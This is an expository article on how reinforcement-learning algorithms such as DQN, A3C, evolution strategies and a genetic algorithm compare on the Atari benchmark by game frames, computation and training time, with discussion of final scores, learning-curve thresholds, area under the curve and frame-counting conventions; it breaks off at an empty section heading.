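# Comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms by frames, computation and wall-clock time

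## The algorithms and what they consume in training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program is called the *agent*, and it acts on an *environment*, such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an *action*, and gets back a new observation and a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. An *episode* is one run from the start until the game ends or a time limit is reached.

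In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the agent which action was right. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the field as a framework for making decisions in sequence under uncertainty and delayed consequences. The delay causes much of the difficulty, because a good move may earn points only after dozens of further moves. The agent also produces its own training data by acting, whereas a program that learns to label photographs starts with existing data. Gathering the data therefore takes time and computation, and their quality depends on how well the agent already plays.

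Because rewards come late, algorithms usually work with the *return*, the sum of all rewards from a given moment on. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At their setting of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Published game scores leave the discount out. As Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out, most agents therefore train on one objective while their designers report another.

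### Forward and backward passes

For a tiny problem, the policy can be a table with one row per situation. A video game has far too many different screens for a table, so researchers use a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose multipliers, the *weights*, change during training. The network takes in the screen as a grid of numbers and outputs a few numbers, typically one for each action.

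A *forward pass* computes a network's outputs from one input. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical network for Atari games, which they took from earlier work at their own laboratory, Google DeepMind. Its input is a stack of four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. Three layers of small filters process the stack in turn, with 32 filters in the first layer and 64 in each of the others. Their results feed a layer of 512 units, and a last layer combines those into one number per action. From these sizes, a forward pass takes on the order of ten million multiplications, however good or bad the weights are.

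To improve the weights by calculus, the training program needs the *gradient*: for every weight, the rate at which the error in the output would change if that weight moved a little. A *backward pass* computes it. The program first makes a forward pass and keeps the intermediate results. It then measures the error at the output and works back towards the input, one layer at a time, using the chain rule. At each layer it does two jobs, each about as large as that layer's share of the forward pass: it carries the error back to the layer before, and it finds the gradient for the layer's own weights. Hence the usual rule of thumb that a backward pass costs about two forward passes. The update itself is simple:

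new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

In practice the program averages the gradient over a *minibatch* of some dozens of inputs before it moves anything.

An agent that only plays needs one forward pass per decision and no backward passes. Training by backpropagation adds backward passes, but some of the methods below learn without them.

### The Atari benchmark

Many comparisons of these methods use old video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, through an emulator called Stella. The software passes Stella one of at most 18 joystick actions and returns the screen image, called a *game frame*, with a reward, typically the change in the game's score since the previous frame. The emulator produces 60 frames a second in real time, and Bellemare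 and colleagues got up to 6,000 a second at full speed.

Castro notes a general sense that the benchmark is "saturated" because further gains have become hard to find, but defends it as useful for studying how algorithms learn. It is also well suited to comparing computing resources and training time, because so many methods have been run on the same games.

Very few agents choose an action on every game frame. Bellemare and colleagues had their agents choose one every fifth frame. DeepMind changed this to every fourth frame in 2015, and four has remained the common setting. With a *frame skip* of four, the emulator repeats each chosen action for four frames, which gives 15 *decision steps* per second of play. The network makes one forward pass every four frames instead of four.

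The network's input is a stack of four frames because a single still image does not show which way a ball is moving. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), the input at game frame t holds frames t, t−4, t−8 and t−12, which span a fifth of a second of play. Most current software also merges the last two frames of each skipped group into one image by taking the brighter value at every pixel. Castro found that altering the skip or the stack can change an algorithm's scores a great deal, so a comparison of two papers should start by checking these settings.

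In its 2015 work, DeepMind also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that it could use one learning rate for all games, whose point scales vary widely. This affects what the scores mean, because an agent trained this way cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

The console is deterministic. The same actions from the same start always lead to the same game, and a policy could score well by repeating one memorised sequence of moves. Researchers have two ways of preventing this:

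- With *random no-op starts*, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before it takes control. This is also how most agents train. In the evaluations by Nair and colleagues, an episode from such a start ended after at most five minutes of play, or 18,000 game frames.
- With *human starts*, the agent takes over in the middle of a game that a person began. Nair and colleagues drew 100 starting points per game from the play of a human professional, let the agent play on until 30 minutes had passed (counting the human's part), and credited it only with the points it won itself.

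Human starts test whether the policy generalises, because they put the agent in situations it may never have met in training. The two procedures give different scores for the same network.

Raw scores also make poor averages, since a good result in one game is 20 points and in another 500,000. The usual remedy is the *human-normalised score*:

100 × (agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

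Random play scores 0% and the reference human 100%. The scale also depends on the starting positions, because the reference scores do. In Seaquest, a score of 10,000 is 49% with the no-op reference scores of Nair and colleagues and 24% with their human-start scores. The scale occasionally fails, as in Video Pinball from human starts, where the random player scored 20,452 and the professional 15,641. The denominator, the human score minus the random score, is then negative, so a better agent gets a lower percentage. Nair and colleagues left that game out of their chart.

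### DQN

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. For each action a in a situation s, its network estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. The agent derives its policy from these estimates by taking the action with the highest Q, except that with probability ε it takes a random one to keep exploring. In the version by Nair and colleagues, ε fell from 1 (entirely random actions) to 0.1 over the first million updates.

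One training cycle begins with a forward pass on the current stack of images. The agent acts, and the program stores what happened as a record of four items: the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. The records go into a *replay memory*, which held a million frames in the setup of Nair and colleagues. The program then draws a minibatch of old records at random and works out, for each one, the target

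y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

which is the reward r that the agent actually received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available in the next situation s′. The error to reduce is the squared gap between y and the network's present estimate, Q(s, a; θ). A backward pass turns that error into a change in the weights θ.

The symbol θ⁻ stands for the weights of the *target network*, an older copy of the first network. Q-learning, the method that DQN adapts, is known to be unstable with neural networks, and one reason is that every update to the weights also shifts the targets for the next update. With a separate copy, the targets stay fixed for thousands of updates, until the program overwrites the old weights with the current ones. Nair and colleagues did this every 60,000 updates in their parallel version of DQN.

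Replay reduces the amount of experience DQN needs, because a single step of play can be used in many updates. Drawing records at random also keeps minibatches from filling with nearly identical consecutive frames. But replay adds computation. Each record drawn from the memory requires a forward pass through each of the two networks and then a backward pass, in addition to the forward pass that chose the action.

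The computation also adds to training time, because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, which makes the updates hard to divide among machines. Nair and colleagues did divide the work, running 100 copies of the game alongside 100 learning processes that sent their gradients to a shared store of weights spread over 31 machines.

### A3C

Mnih and colleagues objected that replay uses more memory and computation for each real step of play, and that it works only with *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn from data that an older policy produced. Their method, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), does not use a replay memory. It runs 16 threads on the cores of a single machine, and each thread plays its own copy of the game. At any moment the copies are in different situations, which provides the variety that DQN gets from random draws.

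The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each action (the "actor"), and a single number V(s), which estimates the return from the current state s (the "critic"). A thread copies the shared weights, plays five decision steps, and then computes the return following each action. It uses V of the state it has reached to estimate the return after the fifth step.

Suppose that the first four actions earned nothing, the fifth earned 1 point, and V of the last situation is 10. With γ at 0.99, the return for the first action is 0.99⁴ × 1 + 0.99⁵ × 10, or about 10.47. If the critic had predicted 10, the action did better than expected by 0.47, and this difference is its *advantage*. The update for the policy goes in the direction

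∇ log π(a | s) × (R − V(s))

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so, while a second term moves V(s) towards the return R. A small bonus for randomness keeps the policy from settling too early on one habit.

The thread then applies its gradient to the shared weights without waiting for the other threads, discards its five steps and starts again. It cannot reuse the steps because this update is valid only for actions that the current policy chose; methods with this restriction are *on-policy*. A3C therefore needs new experience for every update, and it also runs a backward pass on each step of that experience. Mnih and colleagues thought that reintroducing replay could substantially reduce the data their methods need, especially where playing takes longer than updating the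 network.

### Evolution strategies

DQN and A3C both assign credit to single actions. Evolution strategies (ES) judge whole sets of weights by how a complete episode turned out. In the form that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, developed at OpenAI, training keeps one central set of weights θ. Each cycle draws many random noise vectors ε₁ … ε_n, each as long as the list of weights, and adds them to θ one at a time on a small scale σ. Every perturbed network plays an episode and reports one number, its return F_i. The central weights then move by the average of the noise vectors, each multiplied by the return it earned:

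new θ = θ + α × (1 / nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_nε_n)

Here α is the learning rate. Salimans and colleagues refined the method by trying each noise vector both ways, as +ε and −ε, which makes the formula easier to understand. Each pair contributes ε times the difference between its two returns, so θ shifts towards whichever played better. They also replaced the returns with their ranks to keep one extreme score from dominating the average.

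Over many samples this sum approximates the gradient of the return around θ, smoothed by the noise. Such and colleagues therefore class ES as a gradient-based method, although it never makes a backward pass. Salimans and colleagues estimate that omitting the backward pass saves about two thirds of the computation per episode. *Virtual batch normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from a fixed set of reference images, adds some forward passes. Without it, many perturbed networks in some games took the same action whatever was on the screen.

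ES needs a lot of experience. The version by Salimans and colleagues tested about 10,000 perturbed networks for each update to the central weights. It reduced each episode of thousands of frames to a single number, without recording which action earned which reward. However, ES needs no discount factor or value estimates, and the timing of rewards within an episode does not matter.

The episodes are also independent of one another, so they can run on as many processors as are available. The processors hardly need to communicate. If they share the seeds of their random number generators, each can reconstruct the others' noise and needs to send out only its own return. Processors sit idle mainly because episodes differ in length, so Salimans and colleagues capped the length. A cap at twice the average, for example, keeps the processors busy more than half the time even in the worst case.

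### The genetic algorithm

Such and colleagues, at Uber AI Labs, tested whether a method that neither computes nor estimates gradients could train networks of this size. They used a deliberately simple genetic algorithm (GA). It starts with 1,000 randomly initialized networks, each of which plays one full episode of up to 20,000 frames. A network's fitness is its unclipped game score. The 20 best networks become parents. Each member of the next generation is a copy of a randomly chosen parent, with a little random noise added to all of its weights. The algorithm does not use crossover, the mixing of two parents found in many genetic algorithms.

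The best network, the *elite*, passes into the next generation unchanged. One lucky episode could make the wrong network look best, so the program re-tests the top 10 on 30 further episodes each and keeps the one with the highest average. Such and colleagues rightly count these frames as part of training, because the 300 extra episodes on top of 1,000 are nearly a quarter of the total.

Both ES and the GA perturb weights and play whole episodes. ES uses every result to update a single set of weights, while the GA keeps only the best 20 networks and perturbs those to produce the next generation. The GA therefore skips the averaging step of ES, which is slow when there are thousands of noise vectors with millions of entries each. It also worked without virtual batch normalisation.

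Moving a thousand networks of over four million weights each between machines would also be slow. Such and colleagues stored each network as a list of random seeds, one for the starting weights and one for every mutation since. The list takes up a few thousand bytes, and any machine can rebuild the network from it with some extra computation.

### Experience, computation and time

Each of these cycles uses the same three resources. *Experience* is play, measured in game frames. *Computation* here means forward and backward passes, measured in units of one forward pass, U. *Wall-clock time* is the time from the start to the end of training. It depends on the other two, and also on the number of processors and how much of the work can run in parallel. For example, a thousand processors can easily share ten thousand independent episodes, but not ten thousand updates that each depend on the one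 before.

How much a resource matters depends on the problem. An Atari emulator produces frames a hundred times faster than real time, so using them inefficiently may matter very little. A physical robot gathers experience only in real time, so the same inefficiency could rule a method out.

| Method | What happens to a step of experience | Spends most freely | Spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Feeds many updates through the replay memory | Computation per frame, and time | Experience |
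| A3C | Feeds one update | Fresh experience, with a backward pass on each step | Replay memory |
| ES | Adds to one episode's total | Experience | Backward passes; time, given many processors |
| GA | Adds to one episode's total | Experience | Backward passes and averaging; time, given many processors |

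## Why a final score is not enough

Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained A3C on 57 Atari games with 16 CPU cores and reported its human-normalised scores after one day and after four days. The algorithm, network and test procedure (human starts) were the same both times. They compared both results with the scores of five earlier agents from the DQN family.

| Agent | Training | Mean score | Median score |
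|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 days on a GPU | 121.9% | 47.5% |
| Gorila | 4 days on 100 machines | 215.2% | 71.3% |
| Double DQN | 8 days on a GPU | 332.9% | 110.9% |
| Dueling Double DQN | 8 days on a GPU | 343.8% | 117.1% |
| Prioritized DQN | 8 days on a GPU | 463.6% | 127.6% |
| A3C | 1 day on 16 CPU cores | 344.1% | 68.2% |
| A3C | 4 days on 16 CPU cores | 496.8% | 116.6% |
| A3C with a memory layer | 4 days on 16 CPU cores | 623.0% | 112.6% |

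Gorila is Nair and colleagues' parallel version of DQN. Double DQN corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values. The dueling version estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action, and Prioritized DQN replays the most informative records more often.

The comparison covers six agents, excluding the version with memory. After one day, A3C is second by mean score, slightly ahead of Dueling Double DQN, but fifth by median, ahead of only the original DQN. After four days, it is first by mean and third by median. A few games with very high scores can pull up the mean, whereas the median is the score in the middle game of the 57. The one-day results alone could reasonably suggest that A3C excels in a few games and trails the other agents in most. The four-day results support a much better opinion of the same method.

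The training budgets in the other rows differ too. Most of the competing algorithms trained for eight days on a GPU, and the table has no row for DQN after one day. Each row gives a single point on a learning curve, and these points were taken after different amounts of training.

### What "final score" refers to

Even at a fixed budget, researchers have used several different numbers as the final score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) reviewed the practices used on Atari in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* and objected to most of them.

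The score of the *last policy* is the finished agent's average over a set of test episodes, played after a fixed period of training with learning turned off. Bellemare and colleagues used this score in the first Atari benchmarks. Machado and colleagues object that it doesn't measure how quickly the agent learned. An agent can also score well on the test after exploring and playing badly throughout training, whereas they want agents that keep improving as they gather experience. Outside an emulator, a walking robot that explores this way may damage itself.

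DeepMind's 2015 evaluation of DQN tested the network at regular intervals during training and ran the final test on the *best policy*, the version that had scored highest. Many later papers copied the procedure. Machado and colleagues point out that the best score seen in training is biased upwards, because every test involves some luck and the highest of many scores is probably a lucky one. If a policy is always worth 1,000 points and each test has a standard error of 100, the highest of 50 tests will average about 1,225. Machado and colleagues recommend a second, independent test of the chosen policy, which gives an unbiased figure.

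A second test does not address instability, however. Machado and colleagues compared DQN with Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, an older type of value learning that uses hand-designed image features instead of a deep network. In the game Centipede, the Sarsa agent reaches a high score early, then becomes unstable and loses it. DQN's best score is much lower, but its performance declines less. The Sarsa agent wins easily if each agent is judged by its best policy, even though it no longer has that policy when training ends.

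These differences also affect the A3C table. Mnih and colleagues tested A3C with its final weights, while Machado and colleagues list the Double DQN and Prioritized DQN papers among those that tested the best policy found during training, so A3C's rank in the table is, if anything, too low.

Machado and colleagues recommend the *average score of the last episodes played during training*, and they use the last 100. There is no separate test, so the agent has to play well while it learns, and a method that peaks and then collapses gets a low score. Most agents still take a few random actions late in training, but this does little harm on Atari, where policies with some random actions tend to beat policies with none. Evolutionary methods such as ES and the GA do need a separate test, because an average over the last 100 episodes would measure the perturbed copies and not the central network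 or the elite, which is what a researcher would use.

Several recent papers use a longer average for a similar purpose. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and *SafeExplorer* (2026) average the return over the last 10% of training. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) averages over the last 20% of checkpoints and also reports the worst run's result, which a mean can hide.

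### Learning curves that cross

Even with a more careful final score, the main difficulty is that a ranking may hold at only one budget. For example, suppose algorithm A learns fast and then levels off, while algorithm B starts slowly and keeps improving. A also needs less computation per frame, so it processes 10 million game frames an hour, while B processes only 2 million.

| Game frames | A's score | A's hours | B's score | B's hours |
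|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 300 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 50 million | 600 | 5 | 400 | 25 |
| 100 million | 700 | 10 | 700 | 50 |
| 200 million | 750 | 20 | 1,000 | 100 |

At 50 million frames, A scores 600 and B scores 400. The curves meet at 100 million frames, and at 200 million B leads by 1,000 to 750. A leads again when the two are compared by wall-clock time. After 20 hours, A has finished its 200 million frames and scores 750, while B has seen 40 million frames and scores about 310. If A then stays at 750, B needs about 58 hours to catch up. Which algorithm is better therefore depends on the resource used for the comparison and the amount of it.

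Learning curves from real experiments also cross. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict the game's next images and uses those predictions to train its policy. SimPLe was built for 100,000 decision steps, about two hours of play. It outperformed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, with that much play, but PPO had caught up by 500,000 steps.

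*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) describes a similar test of three agents designed for 100,000 steps. When the experimenters trained them for a million steps, SPR and SR-SPR stagnated, and SR-SPR's lead over SPR faded. The third agent, BBF, stayed ahead of both throughout and matched DQN's final score before 200,000 steps. Some rankings therefore survive a longer run, but the longer run is needed to find out which. In this case it took fairly little extra computation. The experimenters made two gradient updates per decision step instead of eight, so a million steps required only 2.5 times as many updates as 100,000 steps at the higher setting.

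An effect can also be barely visible at one training budget and clear at another. *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports how smaller minibatches affected the scores of three data-efficient Atari agents. After 100,000 steps, the usual benchmark budget, they made little difference. After 30 million frames, which is 75 times as much play, the effect was much more pronounced.

### Score at several budgets

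The simplest remedy is to report the score at more than one budget. Machado and colleagues propose 10, 50, 100 and 200 million game frames, with the average of the last 100 training episodes at each point. They applied this to DQN and the Sarsa agent on 60 games. To stop agents from memorising sequences of moves, they used *sticky actions*, a setting in which the emulator ignores the agent's new action a quarter of the time and repeats the previous one. Their results for four of the games include several crossings:

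| Game | Agent | 10 million | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Sarsa | 1,149 | 1,851 | 2,116 | 2,232 |
| | DQN | 694 | 4,552 | 4,977 | 5,701 |
| Seaquest | Sarsa | 748 | 1,204 | 1,327 | 1,403 |
| | DQN | 312 | 1,431 | 1,573 | 1,486 |
| Space Invaders | Sarsa | 458 | 583 | 662 | 760 |
| | DQN | 212 | 687 | 787 | 824 |
| Asterix | Sarsa | 2,088 | 3,411 | 3,768 | 4,395 |
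| | DQN | 1,733 | 3,123 | 3,423 | 2,867 |

At 10 million frames, the Sarsa agent led in all four games. By 50 million, DQN had overtaken it in three, most dramatically in Beam Rider. Over all 60 games, DQN was better in fewer than 20% at 10 million frames, but the two agents were about equal at 100 million. This makes sense because DQN has to learn which features of the screen matter, while the Sarsa agent starts with features that people designed.

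Reporting scores at several points in training also shows how little the later frames can contribute. DQN scored significantly higher at 200 million frames than at 100 million in only 18 of the 60 games, although Machado and colleagues warn that five runs per game may be too few to detect smaller gains. Two hundred million frames is about 38 days of continuous play, and the earlier scores let groups with less computing power compare their agents at 10 or 50 million frames instead.

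Reporting several budgets has its own weaknesses. Scores at four budgets show only roughly where two learning curves cross. A more awkward problem is that an agent's score 50 million frames into a 200-million-frame run may differ from its score in a run planned to last 50 million, because many agents change their settings on a schedule that depends on the total length. Martinez and colleagues, for example, lower the learning rate linearly to zero over training. A quarter of the way through the longer run, the learning rate is still three quarters of its initial value, whereas by the end of the shorter run it would have reached zero and the agent would have settled. The early score may therefore understate what the agent could reach in the shorter run.

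Researchers also tune agents for particular budgets. Data-Efficient Rainbow, one of the agents in the minibatch experiment, is a version of the well-known DQN variant Rainbow tuned for fast early learning. Comparing its first 100,000 steps with those of an agent tuned for 200 million frames tests the tuning as much as the algorithms.

### Resource to threshold

Instead of fixing the budget and measuring the score, one can fix the score and measure the budget. In the notation of Bista, if m_k is the score at checkpoint t_k and τ is the chosen threshold, the measure is

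T_τ = the smallest t_k at which m_k reaches τ

Here t can count frames, hours or anything else that training uses up. The threshold can also combine several conditions, and Bista suggests including a limit on violations where safety matters. *SafeExplorer* applies the idea by counting how often a simulated robot falls over before it first reaches a given reward.

The number of frames or the time a method needs to reach a fixed score is easier to interpret than a final score. A method that needs 10 million frames uses five times as much data as one that needs 2 million, but 2,000 points in a game need not represent twice the skill of 1,000. Mnih and colleagues measured the speed-up from parallel threads this way. With 16 threads, A3C reached a reference score 12.5 times as fast as with one, averaged over seven games.

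However, which algorithm is faster can depend heavily on the threshold. In the invented example, A reaches 600 points after 50 million frames and B after about 83 million. But B reaches 750 points after 117 million frames, while A takes 200 million and never reaches 900.

Martinez and colleagues provide a real case. Their method splits a Q-network into two parts that learn at different speeds, and they tested it on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. The figures for one DQN variant, Dueling DQN, in the miniature Space Invaders are:

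| Threshold | Ordinary version | Split version |
|---|---|---|
| 75 points | 10.0 million steps | 17.1 million steps |
| 100 points | 23.4 million steps | 26.0 million steps |
| 110 points | 33.2 million steps | 32.0 million steps |

By 110 points, the ordinary version has lost its large early lead, and the difference between the two is well within the margin of error. The split version finished higher, at about 139 points against 121. Judged only by the 75-point threshold, the ordinary version would look much better.

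Averaging over several score thresholds makes a comparison depend less on any one of them, but it can hide a reversal. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, developed a method that finds harmful training samples, removes them and retrains. It needs less data than PPO but more computation per round. They measured the time to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of PPO's peak score, relative to PPO's own time, and averaged the three. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method took 88.9% of PPO's time by this average, but 107.5% at the 100% level alone. Someone who wants to match PPO's peak score should therefore expect to wait slightly longer than with PPO, despite the average speed-up. The method used less data than PPO by either measure.

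Researchers now set thresholds in several other ways. *Quantum Optical Reinforcement Learning via Spectrum-Resolved Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference* (2026) uses a fixed value for each task, such as a return of 5,000 for a simulated four-legged robot. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) sets the threshold at 90% of the best result from any run of any method. Martinez and colleagues use the same rule with 99% for experiments on MiniGrid, a set of small navigation puzzles.

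A threshold relative to the best result adapts to each task, but it makes every method's figure depend on which rivals are included. Adding one strong competitor raises the threshold for all the others and could change their order. The best single run is also likely to be a lucky one, for the same reason as the best policy. *SafeExplorer* avoids much of this by plotting the result over a range of thresholds, so that any reversal is visible. This amounts to using the learning curves to find how much training each method needs to reach each score, and it seems the safest of these options.

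The result also depends on what counts as reaching the threshold. The quantum optical study uses the first episode that reaches it, so one lucky episode is enough. To compensate, it also reports a *collapse rate*, which for positive thresholds is the share of later episodes that score less than half the threshold. An agent like the Sarsa player in Centipede would have a high collapse rate. *Structuring Value Representations* smooths the curve before looking for the crossing, and *SafeExplorer* counts only a persistent crossing.

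Another problem is how to treat runs that never reach the target score. Martinez and colleagues average over only the successful runs, which can produce results that look impossible. One of their split agents in the miniature Asterix took an average of 17.2 million steps to reach 35 points but 16.6 million to reach 40, even though no run can reach 40 before 35. Some slow runs probably reached 35 but never 40, so they were left out of the second average.

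In their MiniGrid experiments, Martinez and colleagues therefore report the success rate next to the average time, as does *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*. In the Four Rooms puzzle, 97% of the split runs succeeded within a million steps and none of the ordinary ones did. The ordinary version has no average time, so without the success rate the reader could not tell a slow method from one that fails.

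*Structuring Value Representations* instead gives a failed run the full budget as its time. *EUBRL* (2025) has a similar step limit and describes it as a penalty for failure. The size of the penalty is arbitrary. If nine runs out of ten fail, the average is at least 180 million frames with a limit of 200 million, and at least 360 million with a limit of 400 million.

*SafeExplorer* uses a better method from survival statistics and treats failed runs as *right-censored*, meaning their true count is unknown but at least as large as the count when training stopped. The paper reports the number of runs that succeeded at each threshold and a lower bound that covers all runs, including the failed ones.

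### Area under the learning curve

The score at a budget and the resource to a threshold each use one point on the curve. The *area under the curve* uses all of it. Bista gives the standard formula, which joins neighbouring checkpoints with straight lines and adds up the areas beneath them:

area = sum over k of ½ (m_k + m_{k+1}) × (t_{k+1} − t_k)

*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) argues that a final score can obscure differences in speed and stability, while the area under the learning curve reflects how quickly and consistently an agent improves. Dividing that area by the total length of training makes it easier to read, because the result is the average score over training, as *AltNet* (2025) points out.

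In the invented example, the comparison depends heavily on where training stops. If both algorithms start from zero, A averages about 623 points over 200 million frames and B about 609, although B's final score is a third higher. If both run to 400 million frames without improving further, A averages 686 and B 804. The comparison depends equally on whether the axis is frames or time. Over the first 20 hours, A still averages 623, but B averages only about 142.

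Machado and colleagues also object that the area ignores the order of events. An agent that climbs steadily from 0 to 1,000 points has the same area as one that sinks steadily from 1,000 to 0, though nearly everyone would prefer the first. In Centipede, the Sarsa agent looks much better than DQN by this measure because it spent so long at a high score before its score collapsed. The area also doesn't distinguish steady progress from wild swings around the same average.

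Comparisons between papers also need care. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescales each score so that random play is 0 and the best return among the compared algorithms is 1, then averages over the checkpoints. Adding a stronger algorithm would lower the other algorithms' averages, so these figures are valid only within that study, and the paper describes the average as a within-study measure.

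The same measures now appear in work on language models. *DARE* (2026) presents a way of choosing training problems by their estimated difficulty. It compares methods by the first step at which a model reaches a target accuracy, the speed-up over choosing problems at random, and the area under the accuracy curve. It calculates the area only up to the last step that every method reached, since a longer run would otherwise gain extra area from its final plateau.

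### Score divided by frames

It is tempting to combine the score and its cost in one number. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, objected that leading agents had bought their scores with ever more experience. Budgets had grown from 200 million game frames to 10 billion and then 100 billion, which is more than 52 years of continuous play. Fan proposed a measure of *learning efficiency*:

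learning efficiency = score / number of frames

The complaint is fair, but points per million frames is a poor way to address it. In the invented example, A earns 30 points per million frames at 10 million frames, 12 at 50 million, 7 at 100 million and 3.75 at 200 million. By this measure, A is best when stopped at 10 million frames, with a score of 300. B earns 5 points per million frames both at 10 million frames, where it scores 50 and is nearly useless, and at 200 million, where it scores 1,000 and is the best agent in the table.

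The ratio is the slope of a line from the origin to a point on the learning curve. Most learning curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, so this slope falls as training continues, even while the agent is still improving. If a curve starts slowly, as B's does, the ratio peaks at an intermediate point (50 million frames in the table), usually well before the agent has learned all it can.

The problem disappears when all agents use the same number of frames, but learning efficiency, the score divided by the number of frames, then ranks them in the same order as the score alone. Fan recommends a limit of 200 million frames. In Fan's tables, Rainbow, IMPALA and LASER have mean human-normalised scores of about 874%, 957% and 1,741% at that budget, and their learning efficiencies rank in the same order.

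Dividing scores by frames can obscure the scores when training budgets differ widely. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which reached a mean human-normalised score of 190% and a median of 116% on 26 games after about two hours of play. DQN, with 500 times as much data, had a higher mean (220%) but a lower median (96%) on the same games. EfficientZero's mean score per frame is about 430 times DQN's, almost entirely because it used less data. The ratio also doesn't show what EfficientZero would score with more training. Reporting the score and the number of frames separately takes hardly more space, and it lets a reader with plenty of frames choose differently from one with few.

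## Counting frames and measuring data efficiency

Reporting the score and the number of frames separately requires a shared definition of a frame, which Atari papers lack. With the usual frame skip of four, "50 million frames" may mean 50 million images (about ten days of play) or 50 million decisions (about 39 days).

### Game frames and decision steps

In an appendix, Such and colleagues proposed separate terms for the two ways of counting frames. If the emulator produces 4 billion images and the algorithm uses every fourth one, the 4 billion are "game frames" and the 1 billion it uses are "training frames". They also asked scientists at OpenAI and DeepMind which unit the published figures for DQN, A3C and ES were in, and were told that all three were in game frames.

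"Training frames" is easy to misread, because it sounds like any frames seen during training. Salimans and colleagues had used it that way a few months earlier, when they reported training A2C, their synchronous version of A3C, for 320 million "training frames". By the later definition, that would be 1.28 billion game frames. But they also calculated that ES needs about as much network computation for a billion frames as A3C does for 320 million, because ES has no backward passes or value function. This calculation works only if both figures are in the same unit, so the 320 million are almost certainly game frames.

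The word "step" is also ambiguous. *NASDAQ* (2026) gives its Atari budget as 100,000 time steps and, in the same caption, as 400,000 time steps "in the original environment". *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is clearer because it gives both numbers with their units, 1.25 million decisions and the equivalent 5 million frames, so readers can work out the frame skip.

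The conversions are simple:

game frames = decision steps × frame skip

hours of play = game frames / 216,000

| Game frames | Decision steps (skip of 4) | Playing time | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 100,000 | 1.9 hours | The Atari 100k benchmark |
| 10 million | 2.5 million | 1.9 days | Medium-length tests |
| 200 million | 50 million | 38.6 days | The standard budget since DQN |
| 1 billion | 250 million | 193 days | ES and the GA in 2017 |
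| 6 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.2 years | The GA's extended runs |

Game frames measure how much play the agent needed, while decision steps are more useful for estimating computation, because each decision takes a forward pass. Salimans and colleagues trained ES on Pong with frame skips of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and every run converged after about 100 weight updates. If the games lasted about equally long, the four runs used similar numbers of game frames, but the run without skipping made about four times as many decisions as the run with a skip of four.

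### What belongs in the count

The first Atari benchmarks gave every agent the same number of episodes. Machado and colleagues explain that researchers moved to frames because episodes differ in length from game to game, and in many games a better player survives longer. Suppose two agents each play 5,000 episodes. One lasts 2,000 frames on average, while the other learns early on to last 10,000. They end up with 10 million and 50 million frames, so the faster learner also gets five times as much data.

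The GA's results show how much the number of frames per generation can differ between games. Such and colleagues fixed the number of frames and let the number of generations vary. Six billion frames allowed 348 generations in Enduro and a median of 1,755 in Gravitar. At about 1,300 episodes per generation, an average episode lasted roughly 13,000 frames in Enduro and 2,600 in Gravitar. If the number of generations had been fixed instead, the GA would have used five times as many frames in Enduro as in Gravitar.

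A sensible rule is to count every frame that influenced the choice of final network. The GA's extra tests of its 10 best networks therefore belong in the count, although they change no weights. If Such and colleagues had left them out, a run of a billion frames would have appeared to use about 770 million, or fewer if the best players also played the longest games. The 200 episodes used to compute each final score can be left out, because nothing in training depends on them.

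By the same rule, DQN's usual figure of 200 million frames is too low whenever researchers report the best policy found during training, because it omits the frames from the test games used to identify that policy.

Frames from parallel games also have to be added together. If sixteen threads each play a million frames, the total is 16 million, even if they take no longer than one thread playing a million.

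A correct frame count still leaves out some of what an agent learns from. DreamerV3, like SimPLe, trains on its own predictions of the game, which don't count as frames. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, give an Atari agent a memory that receives each screen through a network already trained to classify photographs, and the frame count doesn't include those photographs. Counting this way is reasonable if the aim is to limit play, but two agents with equal frame counts may have learned from very different amounts of data.

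### How the target changes the answer

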